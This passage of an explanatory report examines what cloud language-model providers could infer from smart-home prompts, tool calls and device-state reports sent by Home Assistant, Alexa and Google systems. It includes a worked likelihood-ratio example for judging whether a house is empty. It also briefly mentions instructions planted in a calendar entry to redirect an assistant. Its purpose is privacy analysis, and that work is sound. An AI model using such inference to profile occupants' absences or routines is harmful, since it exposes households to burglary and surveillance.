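# Privacy risks of sending smart-home commands and device states to cloud language models

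## How cloud home assistants work, and what an honest-but-curious provider is

A smart home has lights, locks, heating and appliances connected to a network, so that people can control them remotely or automate them. Many households control these devices by talking to an assistant, and since 2023 the makers of home assistants have been rebuilding them around large language models, which are programs that learn to interpret and produce language from large amounts of text. The most capable models run in data centres, so a company's computers receive what people tell the assistant, along with much about the state of the home, in a form the company can read. The privacy risk is what the company could infer about the household, even if nobody hacks its computers and the assistant works as intended.

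The change has reached ordinary buyers. Roepel (2026) names Google's Gemini and Amazon's Alexa+ as the market leaders in *Google Gemini Vs. Alexa Plus*. Amazon brought Alexa+ to Germany in May 2026, according to SmartHome Kompass' *Ich rede täglich mit Gemini* (2026), while Google scheduled its first Gemini speaker for August and Apple planned a reworked Siri for the autumn.

### From a sentence to a locked door

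Suppose someone says "I'm off to bed" to a speaker in the hallway. The speaker records the sentence after detecting its wake word, and speech recognition software turns the recording into text. A program called the conversation agent works out from the text what the person wants, and another program carries out the agent's instructions and reads a reply aloud. Home Assistant's *Year of the Voice* (2023) describes this sequence for Home Assistant, open-source software that people run on a computer at home. Assistants that use language models follow the same sequence, but with a different kind of conversation agent.

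When the agent is a language model, the software around it first assembles a prompt, which is all the text sent to the model with the request. The four words about bed are a small part of the prompt, which also contains instructions on how to behave, usually a list of devices, and descriptions of the tools available to the model. A tool is a function that the model can request but cannot run. For example, the GetTime tool in Home Assistant's developer documentation has a name, a plain description and an optional time zone. To use a tool, the model outputs a tool call, a structured request with the tool's name and the values to fill in. The home system runs the function and returns the result to the model as more text.

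One request can take several such rounds. After "I'm off to bed", the model might request the state of the front door, receive "unlocked", issue calls to lock it, switch off the lights and lower the heating, and then write a sentence for the speaker to read out. The sample code in the same documentation allows up to ten rounds. Each result passes through the model, so a model in a data centre receives the current states of devices, such as "front door unlocked", as well as the user's original words.

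### Why a language model needs more context

Home Assistant's original engine compared the user's sentence with a set of known patterns. According to Home Assistant's user documentation, "Turn off lights in the bedroom" worked if the home had an area named "bedroom". "I'm off to bed" would have matched nothing unless someone had written an automation for it.

Commercial assistants were more flexible but had a similar limit. The company's cloud transcribed the speech, used statistical models to extract an intent, and passed the intent to a skill, a small application for one kind of task (Edu, Such and Suarez-Tangil, 2019, *Smart Home Personal Assistants*). If a request fitted no skill, the assistant apologized or chose the nearest match. *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), which introduced an assistant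 called HomeLLaMA, gives the example of a user who told Apple's Siri that a party was beginning and to let all the guests in. Siri returned web search results. Users could close such gaps only by adding triggers and actions by hand.

A language model needs no such list of phrases, because its training covers what people generally mean by going to bed or letting guests in. But its training doesn't cover the details of a particular home. To switch off a lamp, it needs to know that the lamp exists and what it is called, and to work out whether the door needs locking, it needs the state of the lock. The prompt or tool calls must supply these facts, and there is always pressure to supply more. Among the research systems that Huang and colleagues review, HomeGPT sends the command together with detailed device states, and SAGE adds the history of earlier conversations so that its plans suit the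 user's habits. Even a shopping list can require earlier commands. A user who has just said "Add milk to my shopping list" can follow it with "Add rice", and Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025) explains that this works because the older engine shares its most recent commands with the language model.

The older assistants were not private either. In the systems that Edu and colleagues studied, only the wake word stayed on the speaker. The rest of what the user said went to the cloud, and instructions for a lamp or a lock often passed through the device maker's cloud as well. Language models have therefore expanded an existing flow of data for Alexa owners, but for someone whose hub matched sentences on a computer at home, connecting a cloud model can send household data outside the home for the first time.

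### Platform assistants and home hubs

How much a company sees depends on who runs which part, and two arrangements cover most homes.

In a platform assistant, such as Alexa+ or Gemini for Home, one company runs the model and stores the list and states of the user's devices in its own cloud. Amazon describes Alexa+ as a set of language models, hosted on its Bedrock service, that work with "experts", which are groups of systems, instructions and programming interfaces that each handle one kind of task, such as smart-home control. According to *Amazon's Next-Gen Voice Assistant*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, a routing system picks a model for each request from a set that includes Anthropic's Claude and Amazon's Nova.

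Smart homes relied on a central cloud before they used language models. In *Sovereign*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2020) analyzed Samsung's SmartThings and found that its cloud maintained every device's identity, relayed messages between devices and enforced the rules for access among devices and applications. They found similar designs at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and concluded that such a cloud can see all the user's commands and all the data the home exchanges through it.

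A home hub is a computer in the house that runs software such as Home Assistant, controls the devices itself, and may call a cloud model for help. Home Assistant has let models from Google and OpenAI control devices since its June 2024 release (*AI agents for the smart home*, 2024). To add Claude, the user opens an Anthropic account, registers a credit card, copies a secret key into the hub, and chooses which devices the model may reach, according to Home Assistant's *Anthropic* page. By default, the hub tries its own engine first and sends the model only the requests that engine cannot handle, so "Turn on the kitchen light" is processed in the house, but "It's dark in the kitchen, can you help?" may go to the cloud.

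| Task | Platform assistant | Home hub calling a cloud model |
|---|---|---|
| Turning speech into text | The company's cloud | Software the user picks, at home or in a cloud |
| Keeping the device list and states | The company's cloud | The hub, which shares the devices the user has selected |
| Running the language model | The same company | An outside company, through the user's own account |
| Carrying out tool calls | The company's cloud, often by way of the device maker's | The hub |

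The hub's owner can also replace the cloud model with a smaller local model that runs on hardware in the home, so no prompt leaves the home. A platform assistant's user has no equivalent option, because the company stores the device list.

### The honest-but-curious provider

Any estimate of what a provider could learn needs an assumption about how the provider behaves. The usual one comes from secure computation, a field of cryptography that Andrew Yao, followed by Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson, founded in the 1980s. They studied how people who do not trust each other can compute a result from their combined private data without showing that data to one another. Goldreich's *Secure Multi-Party Computation* (1998) defines a semi-honest party as one that follows the agreed procedure but keeps a record of everything it computes and receives. "Honest-but-curious" means the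 same thing, and Canetti, Damgaard and colleagues were using that phrase by 2001.

Goldreich turns the idea into an exact test of privacy. Two parties hold inputs x and y and compute a function f, which gives f₁(x, y) to the first party and f₂(x, y) to the second. The second party's view consists of y, its own random choices, and every message it receives. The procedure is private against the second party if some efficient program S, given only y and f₂(x, y), can produce a fake view that no efficient test can distinguish from a real one. The second party then learns nothing from the messages beyond its own input and output, because it could have generated such a view itself by running S.

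An ordinary cloud assistant fails this test about as badly as possible. Here x is the household's prompt and y is the provider's model. Ideally the household gets the answer and the provider gets nothing, so S would have to fabricate a convincing prompt from the model alone. But the provider receives the prompt itself in readable form, and S cannot tell from the model that this household's front door was unlocked at 10.40 last night.

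Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation*, apply the honest-but-curious assumption to language-model services. Their server provides the service faithfully but actively tries to learn the client's private information. It sees everything that goes into and comes out of the model, which in a home includes the tool calls and their results. It may use a lot of computing power, for instance to train a separate model that recovers text the client has disguised, and it may count how often words recur over a long period. Goldreich's version also lets a party use whatever it knew beforehand. A company that sold the speaker can already know a lot about the client. Edu and colleagues list name, address, telephone number and payment details among the data in an Alexa account.

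An honest-but-curious provider carries out its task as promised. It does not give wrong answers, swap in a different model from the one it promised, or request the state of the bedroom lights when nothing in the user's sentence calls for it. A malicious provider might do all of these. Goldreich points out that even with a trusted referee, no procedure can stop a party from refusing to take part, supplying a false input, or quitting halfway.

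Other threats to the same household need different defences. Encryption in transit stops a network eavesdropper from reading messages between the home and the data centre, but it doesn't stop the provider, which holds the key at the far end. The SmartThings cloud that Zhang and colleagues studied could view every command although its connections used standard encryption. A second login step helps against someone who steals a password, but a provider needs no password to read its own servers. An attacker who plants instructions, for example in a calendar entry that the assistant will read aloud, tries to change what the assistant does. An honest-but-curious provider changes nothing, so the household would have no sign that it was reading their data.

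### What is at stake in the home

Huang and colleagues state the honest-but-curious assumption most clearly for this setting. In their threat model, the cloud model runs on a server whose operators return correct results but investigate every query. They say such a server could expose three kinds of information. The first is identity, in which they include preferences as well as names and other identifying details. The second is home configuration, meaning which devices a home has, their names and rooms, and the rules that connect the devices. The third is the household's routines, such as exercise, cooking or bedtime.

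Inference leakage is the exposure of a private fact through messages that do not contain it. Huang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks at 9 pm for a cool living room and the television, and at 10 pm for a check on the doors and windows and a comfortable bedroom. The obvious inference is that the user will watch television for an hour and then go to bed, though neither command mentions sleep. Deleting names from the text does not prevent this kind of leakage. Their experiments cover only part of their threat model. They measure how often an attacker can pick a genuine command out of a group of false ones, which is relevant to inferring routines but does not show how well a provider could reconstruct a home's configuration or identify its occupants by name.

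### How well the assumption fits a real company

The honest-but-curious model lets a household ask what a company could learn from its data without first proving a breach or a bad motive. Goldreich also thought the assumption realistic because altering a program inside a complex application may be hard, whereas recording what passes through it is easy, and the operating system may keep such records anyway. Cloud services keep logs to find faults and bill customers. A new owner or product team could later study logs that nobody studies today, so a protection that depends on the company remaining uninterested is weak.

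Cryptographers regard the honest-but-curious adversary as a mild one. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell argue that it mainly fits accidental leaks between parties who essentially trust each other. They propose an intermediate adversary that will cheat if it expects to get away with it. They think this describes many businesses, which fear the embarrassment of exposure more than they value honesty for its own sake. Under their definition, a procedure has deterrent ε if it catches any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε. Their basic construction reaches one half, and a version that requires more work reaches nine tenths. A household using a commercial assistant has no such procedure, so if the company quietly kept more data than it had promised, ε would be close to zero.

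In cryptography, requiring a party to follow the protocol limits what it can do because the parties agree on the protocol beforehand. With a platform assistant, the company writes the protocol and can change it with a software update. If Alexa+ or Gemini began collecting the state of every device with every request, the company would still be following its own rules and would still count as honest. The requirement limits the provider more on a home hub, where other people write the software and the owner chooses which devices the model is allowed to reach.

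The assumption is too harsh in other respects, because it describes a provider that keeps every message indefinitely and devotes its best analysts and ample computing power to each home. Real companies work under privacy law, published terms and internal limits on staff access, and analysing one family's bedtimes may cost more than the result is worth. An honest-but-curious analysis therefore gives an upper limit on what a provider could learn by watching alone. How close a company comes to that limit depends on its terms and conduct, which can't be determined from a threat model.

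## What data leaves the home

An honest-but-curious provider can study only the data it receives, so the risk depends first on what a home sends out. A home hub usually sends a prompt only when its own engine cannot handle a request. The company behind a platform assistant receives such requests too, along with reports that devices send whether or not anyone speaks.

### The prompt a home hub writes

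Home Assistant publishes its code, so anyone can check what it sends. The prompt opens with general instructions, which the owner can edit, on how the assistant should answer. A line about location follows. If the owner has assigned the speaker to a room, such as the hallway, Home Assistant includes the user's room and floor in this line and instructs the model to apply general commands such as "turn on the lights" to that area. The provider therefore learns which room a person spoke from even if the person never mentions it.

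The device list comes next. It is made up of entities, each a single thing that the hub can read or control, so a smart plug may appear twice, once as a switch and once as a power meter. For each entity, the list gives a name and any alternative names, a type such as "light" or "lock", and the area of the home. The hub includes only entities that the owner has exposed to voice assistants, so owners can limit what is sent by exposing fewer of them. The list can still be long. In *Programmatically manage exposed entities for Assist/Ollama (WebSocket API)*, a Home Assistant forum user reported more than 300 entities exposed by default, so many that the model recited the list instead of answering.

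The hub assembles this text before the model interprets the request, so it cannot tailor the list to what was asked. Someone who asks for the capital of Peru also sends the names of all the exposed lamps and locks. The hub leaves the list out only when the model does not have permission to interact with devices, a setting described in Home Assistant's *OpenAI*.

### Live states, and why they left the prompt

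In earlier versions of Home Assistant, each entry in the list also included the entity's current state and some of its attributes, and the prompt gave the time and date. So every request that reached the model, whatever its subject, disclosed whether the front door was locked at that moment.

Current versions send a "static context", as the code labels it, which lists the names, types and areas of entities but not their states. To find out whether a lamp is on, the model must call a tool, GetLiveContext. The change surprised some owners. In the forum thread *LLM Static Context*, a user reported asking for the living room light to be 20% brighter and getting no response from the light. The hub's debugging view showed only entities and their areas, so the model had no starting brightness to add 20% to.

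Another user in the thread explained that the design lets a model reuse its work on the beginning of a prompt, which is possible only while that beginning stays the same. If a lamp's state is listed near the top and changes, the model must process everything after it again, including the long tool definitions, and the reply starts later. Home Assistant's developers moved the time and date into a tool for the same reason. An early version of the prompt for outside apps also left out states, to avoid unnecessary load according to a comment in Home Assistant's code. Any privacy gain seems to have been a side effect of designing for speed.

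When the model gets device states through a tool, a question about cooking times no longer sends the state of the locks. The privacy gain shrinks once the model calls the tool. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol* documentation page describes the result as a snapshot of the current state of the exposed entities, so a question about one window can also send the state of the television and the thermostat. Forum users who wanted dimming to work advised each other to instruct the model to fetch the live context first, which makes full snapshots more frequent.

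Software that connects to the hub in other ways may not follow the newer design. When the user with the dim living room sent the same request through a separate integration to n8n, a workflow automation tool, the prompt included the light's "on" state but not its brightness. An owner has to check the particular integration to know what data leaves the house.

### What owners add to the prompt

Much of the text that leaves a hub comes from the owner. A script is a named sequence of actions, such as dimming the lights and starting a film. According to Home Assistant's *Exposing scripts to LLM conversation agents*, the hub converts each exposed script into a tool that the model can call, with a description and an explanation of every input, instead of including it in the list of devices.

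The same page advises owners to describe densely and clearly what a script does and when the model should run it. Descriptions can often run to about 1,024 characters, and a home may expose up to 128 tools. This advice is good for reliability, but the descriptions also record how the household lives, and the hub sends them with each request even if the model never runs the scripts. If a script returns a result for the model to evaluate, the hub also sends whatever the script looked up. Scripts don't appear in the static context that the debugging view shows, so an owner who used that view to audit the prompt would miss them.

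Owners can also write instructions that the hub fills in again for each request. Home Assistant's 2024 announcement presented this as a way to share real-time information about the house with the model. An instruction that inserts a bedroom motion sensor's reading would include that reading in every prompt, even if the static context omits it. The OpenAI integration has an option to include the home's location in web searches, and it can send recorded speech to OpenAI for transcription.

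Other messages need no spoken request at all, because an automation can call a cloud model by itself:

- One example in the 2024 announcement sends the full state of a music player to a model when the player's state changes, and skips the song if the model identifies it as country music.
- Home Assistant's 2025 review of its AI features shows a template that sends a picture from a chicken coop every five minutes to count the birds. That makes 288 pictures a day.
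- The same review describes sending a camera picture to a model when something moves at the door, and an optional button that sends an automation's configuration, together with the titles of all existing automations, to get a suggested name.

The owner sets up each of these flows and can send them to a local model instead. But a hub that uses them with a cloud model may already send more than the single sentence people usually imagine. In 2024 the project's developers speculated about passing every state change in a house to a language model, which could judge whether a front door opening at night was suspicious. A cloud model in that role would receive about as much data as a platform assistant's company does.

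### Apps that reach into the hub

In the arrangements described so far, the hub calls the model. With the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to other software, someone chatting with Claude or ChatGPT can instead let the app call the hub. This changes the limits on what the model can read.

Home Assistant offers such an app two built-in sets of tools. Device control can read and operate only the exposed entities. The set named Home Assistant can read all entities, logs and history, and can perform any action. The main connection requires an administrator's account and by default offers the app both sets, along with any that later integrations add. Connections that owners set up before this option existed keep their narrower selection. An owner who has exposed only four lamps to the voice assistant may thus connect an app that can read every sensor in the house,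 including past readings.

Claude asks the user's permission before it uses a tool, unless the user has chosen to always allow it. An owner can also make the connection read-only, which stops Claude from controlling devices but not from reading the home's data. Running the desktop app on a home computer doesn't limit this access, because Claude still connects to the hub from the cloud.

### What research prototypes send

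Researchers who build assistants with language models have made similar choices. HomeGPT includes detailed device states with each command, much like Home Assistant's older design.

Sasha, a prototype from Evan King and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin, handles loose requests such as "make it cozy". The model first receives the command with a list of the home's devices and picks out the relevant ones, then plans changes to them in a later stage. This filtering keeps irrelevant details out of the planning stage, but the provider has already received the device list.

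SAGE, from Dmitriy Rivkin and colleagues at Samsung, gives the model tools and lets it choose what to fetch, so the prompt for a simple request can be short. But the tools can also access the user's calendar, email, and history of earlier requests, so SAGE's prompts can contain more about a person than a list of device states would. None of the three systems was designed to hide information about the home from the model's provider.

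### What device makers report to Amazon

With a platform assistant, most of the data flows between companies. A lamp or lock from another manufacturer usually connects to Alexa through an add-on, which Amazon used to call a skill. The add-on is software from the device's maker that exchanges messages with Amazon's cloud. Amazon's developer documentation, last revised in September 2026, specifies which messages the maker should send and when.

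The first exchange is discovery, in which Amazon's cloud requests a description from the add-on when a customer adds a device. In an example from Amazon's *Alexa.ChangeReport Interface 3*, the description of a lamp contains an identifier, the manufacturer, the model, the serial number, the firmware and software versions, and a "friendly name", "Living Room Light". It also lists what the lamp can do and which of its properties Amazon can read. A set of such descriptions amounts to an inventory of the home's connected devices before anyone has used them.

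After that, states reach Amazon in two main ways. One is the state report, in which Amazon's cloud requests a device's current state and the add-on replies within eight seconds with every readable property. The documentation lists four occasions for such a request. A customer may ask a question, such as whether the front door is locked, or view the device on a screen. An automation may check the state before it runs. Amazon may also check it for what it calls an ambient feature, such as adjusting the thermostat according to whether anyone is home. The last two can happen while the customer is asleep or out.

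In a change report, the device maker sends Amazon a device's state without being asked. The documentation calls for a report whenever a reportable property changes for any reason, and Amazon expects it within three seconds. If a customer switches a light on by hand, the maker reports that the power is on, along with the brightness and any other unchanged properties. The report also gives the cause of the change: use of the maker's app, a routine poll of the device, physical contact with the device, or use of Alexa. The maker should retry at least twice after certain delivery errors.

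Each reported value includes the time it last changed. Amazon illustrates this with a lamp that a customer turns on at 8 am, sets to blue at noon, turns off at 8 pm and turns on again at 9 pm. The 9 pm report still includes the color, with noon as its time. A company that missed the noon message could therefore still learn from the 9 pm report when the customer changed the color.

Besides lamps, Amazon's examples include a lock that reports whether it is locked, unlocked or jammed. A washing machine can report when it moves from wash to rinse to spin, though the customer can't control those changes through Alexa. Losing or regaining a connection also triggers a report.

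For each command given through Alexa, the device's maker must send two messages, a reply to the command and a change report. If Alexa locks a door, turns off two lights and lowers the heating, the makers send eight messages. Each message reports the device's other readable properties as well as the one that changed.

Amazon requires a device maker to send change reports only for properties that the maker marked during discovery as reported proactively. Amazon recommends marking every reportable property this way and warns that otherwise the Alexa app cannot show the device's current state. Makers therefore have a commercial reason to comply, but the documentation shows only what Amazon asks for, and actual devices may send less or send it late. When a customer disables the add-on, the maker's authorization lapses and the reports can stop.

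### What Google saves

Google's Nest Privacy Hub, a help page for customers, lists what the company saves when people use its connected home products, whereas Amazon's documentation specifies individual messages.

| Category | Examples on Google's list |
|---|---|
| Setup information | Device names and types, the home address, where each device stands |
| Sensor data | Motion, light, temperature, humidity, smoke, carbon monoxide, and sleep information derived from readings |
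| Audio and video | Camera footage, recognized faces, detected people and sounds, coughing and snoring events, depending on the customer's settings |
| Device usage | Thermostat adjustments by hand, when heating or cooling starts and stops, settings, voice and touch interactions |
| Technical data | Serial numbers, network addresses, Wi-Fi signal strength, other devices on the home network, nearby access points |
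| Services | Subscriptions, features in use, start and end dates |

Google, like Amazon, collects much of this data without anyone speaking. A Nest thermostat senses motion and presence to save energy, and Google records changes someone makes by turning the dial. Google also collects technical data about other companies' devices on the same home network. After a customer deletes their account, Google's thermostats keep sending data and their network address until the customer disconnects them from Wi-Fi.

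Some raw data stay in the home. The second-generation Nest Hub, a display with a radar sensor that can track sleep, processes the sound of coughing and snoring on the device and sends Google only a record that each event occurred. The recording stays private, but a log of when a person coughs at night is still health information.

Further down, the page has a separate list of the information Google uses to provide Gemini for Home, its language-model assistant. The list includes transcripts of what people say and of the assistant's responses, facts that users have asked it to remember, and feedback. It also includes the home's nickname, the names of rooms and devices, the members of the home, the status of devices, the automations the household has created, and location, which can come from the speaker, the internet address, or the home and work addresses in a user's Google account. The list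 covers essentially everything that Huang and colleagues mean by home configuration. The same record also includes the household's members, which could make it easier to tie the data to named people.

### The voice itself

A transcript contains the words of a request, while a recording also contains the speaker's voice and any background noise, so it is a separate disclosure. Assistants listen for the wake word on the device but differ in what they do next.

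Until 28 March 2025, some Amazon customers could use Alexa without sending Amazon their voice recordings. With the "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" setting on, the speaker converted speech to text itself and sent Amazon the text. The setting worked only on the fourth-generation Echo Dot, Echo Show 10 and Echo Show 15, and only for US customers who used English. Amazon said that fewer than 0.03% of customers had used it, and told those who had by email that Alexa's generative AI features relied on cloud processing. Echo devices now send Amazon the audio of every request, including requests to Alexa+. The loss of privacy was limited because Amazon already received the commands as text, which discloses most of what matters about the home.

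Gemini for Home works the same way. According to the Privacy Hub, the speaker sends nothing while it waits, and it sends the request to Google's servers once it detects "Hey Google" or something it mistakes for the phrase. For some queries, and in the conversational mode Gemini Live, the microphone stays on briefly after the answer so that anyone in the room can follow up without the wake phrase. Google keeps the recording only if the user has turned on a setting for it, but it saves the text in Home History, the log that Google's *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity* describes.

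Apple has kept more of the work on its devices. Since 2021, iPhones with recent processors have converted Siri requests to text on the phone. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that a rebuilt Siri would use models based on Gemini. These would run on Apple's devices and on Private Cloud Compute, Apple servers designed to stop Apple from reading the data they process. Whether the design can achieve this depends on trusted hardware.

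Home Assistant lets owners run speech recognition at home, through a company such as OpenAI, or through the project's paid cloud service. Running it at home can reduce accuracy. *2026.9*, the announcement of the September release, introduced a new cloud engine for subscribers to test (Frenck, 2026). An owner who picks a cloud engine sends out a recording of every voice command, even one like "Turn on the kitchen light" that the hub could have handled entirely at home.

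### Bedtime in a home with six devices

The two arrangements can be compared using a hypothetical home with a networked lock, three lights, a thermostat and a television. At 22:40 someone says "I'm off to bed" to the hallway speaker. In the first arrangement, the home runs Home Assistant with a cloud model, and the owner has written one script. The hub sends the following prompt, shortened here.

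| Text in the prompt | What it discloses |
|---|---|
| You are a voice assistant for Home Assistant. Keep answers short. | Which software the home runs |
| You are in area Hallway (floor Ground Floor). | Where the person was standing |
| Front Door, lock, Hallway | The front door has a lock that software can open |
| Hall Light, light, Hallway | A device and its room |
| Kitchen Light, light, Kitchen | A device and its room |
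| Mia's Night Light, light, Nursery | A child's room, and probably the child's name |
| Thermostat, climate, Living Room | The assistant can control the heating |
| Living Room TV, media player, Living Room | A device and its room |
| Tools: GetLiveContext, HassTurnOn, HassTurnOff | The kinds of action the model can take |
| Tool: night_heating. "Lowers the heating to 17 degrees. Use when the last adult goes to bed." | A household habit, in the owner's words |
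| I'm off to bed | What the person is about to do |

The prompt contains no time, but the provider knows when it arrived. The model then calls GetLiveContext, and the hub returns something like this: front door unlocked, hall light on, kitchen light off, Mia's night light on, thermostat heating at 20 degrees, television playing. The model received all six states but needed perhaps four. It issues calls to lock the door, turn off the hall light and the television, and run the heating script. The provider generated those calls, so it also knows what the home did next.

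Suppose the same home uses Alexa, with all six devices connected through their makers' add-ons. Two minutes earlier, the same person had pressed the kitchen light's switch on the way out of the room. The light's maker sends Amazon a change report, shown below with field names from Amazon's documentation and invented values.

| Field | Value | What it discloses |
|---|---|---|
| name | ChangeReport | A property of a device has changed |
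| scope token | A long code | Which customer the report concerns |
| endpointId | kitchen-light-01 | Which light, and through the discovery record its name, model and serial number |
| cause | PHYSICAL_INTERACTION | Somebody operated the light by hand |
| powerState | OFF, 22:38:12.52 | When the light went off, to a hundredth of a second |
| uncertaintyInMilliseconds | 0 | How exact that time is |
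| brightness | 75, last changed 18:05:40 | When somebody last adjusted the light |
| connectivity | OK | The light has power and a network connection |

The home hub's model provider could see at 22:40 that the kitchen light was off, but not when or how it had gone off. If nobody had spoken to the speaker that evening, the provider would have received nothing. Amazon would still have received the report on the kitchen light, followed by reports on the hall light and the lock as the person dealt with them by hand. But the hub's prompt contains the owner's sentence about the last adult, which change reports cannot include. The hub sends occasional, detailed snapshots, while the platform's devices send a continuous record of small facts.

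### Which data reach the language model

A home hub sends the prompt and the tool results to the model. An owner can read most of this text in the debugging view, and the hub's code is open. Companies that run platform assistants document what data reaches their clouds in far more detail than what happens to it there.

Amazon's developer documentation traces a change report only as far as an entry point called the event gateway, whose reply confirms only that it has accepted the event for further validation and processing. Amazon says the reports let Alexa inform customers about their devices by voice, in the app and on screens, which doesn't require a language model to read each report. Alexa+ could store device states elsewhere and have the model fetch them when needed, as Home Assistant now does, or it could include a summary of the home in every prompt. The documentation doesn't specify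 which, or whether a language model makes the decisions behind the ambient features. Google lists device status among the information it uses to provide Gemini for Home, but doesn't specify whether the model receives the status of every device with every request.

Amazon and Google hold a home's device reports whether or not a model reads them, so the difference between what the platform collects and what the model receives matters little to a household worried about those companies themselves. The difference matters more when another company supplies the model, as may happen at Amazon, where Claude is one of the models that can answer a request. It also matters more when logging and human review work differently for prompt text than for data in a device database. An analysis of an honest-but-curious platform should therefore assume that the company has the whole stream of device reports.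 For an outside company that serves only the model, the analysis should assume access only to the prompts, the tool calls and the results that the home or platform returns.

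## What commands and device states reveal about routines and the home

A provider can read some facts directly from a prompt or a change report, such as the state of the front door at 22:40. It can deduce other facts only by combining messages, and this inference leakage is harder to prevent.

### How two commands disclose an evening

The two evening commands that Huang and colleagues describe suggest an hour of television followed by bed. The second command is for a different room, and people usually check every door and window when they don't expect to go out again. This inference requires only common knowledge about evenings, which a language model has learned in training.

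From two commands, the provider learns about one evening. If a similar pair arrives on most weeknights, the provider has learned a routine and can notice the nights when the commands arrive late or not at all.

In *Silent Leaks*, a student project on home assistants, Breitmeyer, Henry and colleagues write that a prompt without direct identifiers can still disclose, for example, that a home is empty every weekday from nine to five or that a child wakes at 2 am. They expect the problem to be worse in assistants that summarize long histories into prompts or keep logs of tool calls. They raise the question of how to measure such leaks, but the project description gives no results.

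### Times, names and silences

The table below uses invented messages to show what a provider might deduce. The last column gives an innocent explanation for each message, because most of these deductions are guesses.

| Subject | What the provider receives | Likely deduction | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupancy | The front door locks at 8:40 and nothing changes until 17:50, five days a week | Nobody is home during working hours | Someone is home and uses no connected devices |
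| Sleep | "I'm off to bed" at 22:40, then the first kitchen light at 6:30 | The speaker sleeps for under eight hours | The speaker reads until midnight |
| Children | A lamp called "Mia's Night Light" in a room called Nursery, on at 2 am | A young child lives there and wakes at night | The child has grown up and the name has stayed |
| Illness | The bathroom light comes on four times a night for a week, and the heating stays up on working days | Someone is ill at home | The household has a guest or a new baby |
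| Layout | Each device's area and floor, and the order in which lights come on | Which rooms exist and which are next to each other | The owner grouped devices for convenience |
| Security | The front door is often unlocked at bedtime, and the list contains no lock for the back door | The back door has an ordinary lock, and the front door is often open | The owner has not exposed the back-door lock to the assistant |

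Device names disclose the most about home configuration, because owners choose names that people will understand. Script descriptions can add to this. For example, the heating script in the six-device home refers to "the last adult", which suggests that more than one adult lives there. A provider that receives such text with every request has this information from the first day, but it needs longer to learn routines because it has to see them repeat.

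The order of sensor events can reveal a person's movements through the home. *TRACE* (Shi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recognizes activities from a home's sensors. For each short period, it lists the rooms whose sensors detected something, in order, and if nothing happens it records the person as still in the last room. If the last event came from a sensor at the entrance and no other sensor responds in the next three minutes, the system marks the person as "out of home".

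A platform company could apply a similar rule to change reports. For the model provider behind a home hub, a day without requests is much weaker evidence that the house is empty, because the hub may have handled simple commands itself.

Even a full record can be ambiguous. Shi and colleagues give the example of a person sitting at a dining table, who could be eating, reading or working. The time of day, the previous activity and the person's usual habits help to tell these apart, and a provider with several weeks of messages has all three.

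Health is a sensitive case, and researchers are deliberately trying to infer it from home sensors. Clinicians look at whether older patients can still cook, wash and take medicine on their own, because trouble with such tasks often precedes dementia (Civitarese, Fiori and colleagues, 2024, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Recognizers for Activities of Daily Living*). Sensors at home could pick up changes that occasional appointments miss. *DISCOVER* (Karpekov, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) groups a household's recurring sequences of sensor events without fixed categories, and can then follow how one person's habits drift over time. The paper proposes this as a possible aid to spotting early cognitive decline, but leaves the test to future long-term studies. A company that stores years of change reports would have the data for the same analysis, without a doctor's involvement or a request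 from the patient.

### Working out whether the house is empty

Several weak clues can together support a strong conclusion. Suppose a provider wants to know whether a house is empty at ten on a weekday morning. It starts with odds of 1 to 1, meaning that an empty house and an occupied one are equally likely. Each clue multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing the clue if the house is empty divided by the probability of seeing it if someone is home. The numbers here are illustrative.

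| Clue | Probability if empty | Probability if occupied | Likelihood ratio | Odds of an empty house | Probability of an empty house |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| The front door locked at 8:40 | 60% | 10% | 6 | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| The thermostat is set back | 80% | 20% | 4 | 24 to 1 | 96% |
| No lights have changed | 90% | 45% | 2 | 48 to 1 | 98% |

A locked door, lowered heating and unchanged lights together raise the provider's estimated probability that nobody is home from 50% to 98%, without camera footage or speech from the household. Each state alone is weaker evidence, because people lock doors and turn down heating for many reasons, and lights often stay unchanged on a bright morning.

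The result is too confident, because the multiplication treats the clues as independent. If L is the lock, T the thermostat and N the lack of changes to lights, the correct calculation is:

odds(empty | L, T, N) = odds(empty) × [P(L | empty) / P(L | occupied)] × [P(T | L, empty) / P(T | L, occupied)] × [P(N | L, T, empty) / P(N | L, T, occupied)]

Each ratio after the first must account for the clues before it. Suppose an automation lowers the heating whenever the front door locks. Once the provider has seen the door lock, the thermostat change is certain whether or not anyone is home, so its ratio falls from 4 to 1 and the odds fall to 12 to 1, or 92%. Suppose also that on most mornings when the door locks and someone stays behind, that person works at a desk by a window and touches no lamps. The lights then add almost no evidence, and the odds fall to 6 to 1, or 86%. A provider that trusted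 the 98% figure would expect to be wrong about one morning in fifty but would be wrong about one in seven.

The estimate also depends on the starting odds. If a retired couple leave the house empty on only one morning in ten, the odds that it is empty start at 1 to 9. The lock alone raises them to 6 to 9, or a 40% chance, so the house is still more likely to be occupied. A provider can improve on general assumptions by watching the same home for longer. A "We're back" at 17:50 confirms an earlier guess that the house was empty, and after enough such days the provider can count how often each clue preceded a confirmed absence. If the heating always drops seconds after the door locks, the provider can also stop counting the thermostat as separate evidence.

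### How well language models recognize daily activities

Setting rules by hand for millions of homes would be impractical, so researchers have long trained classifiers to recognise what residents are doing. These classifiers need recordings labelled with the resident's activities, and they adapt poorly to homes with different sensors. A language model already has general knowledge about how people cook, sleep and leave the house. In 2024 Civitarese and colleagues tested whether that knowledge could replace the labelled recordings, an approach called zero-shot recognition.

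The ADL-LLM system first turns sensor signals into states with a start and an end, such as the fridge door being open from 12:32 to 12:33. It cuts the record into windows of 16 or 60 seconds and describes each one in plain sentences from the resident's point of view, for example that the person is in the kitchen, opens the fridge, then moves to the couch. The prompt adds the approximate time of day, the rooms and monitored objects in the home, and a list of possible activities. It instructs OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to reason step by step and pick one activity.

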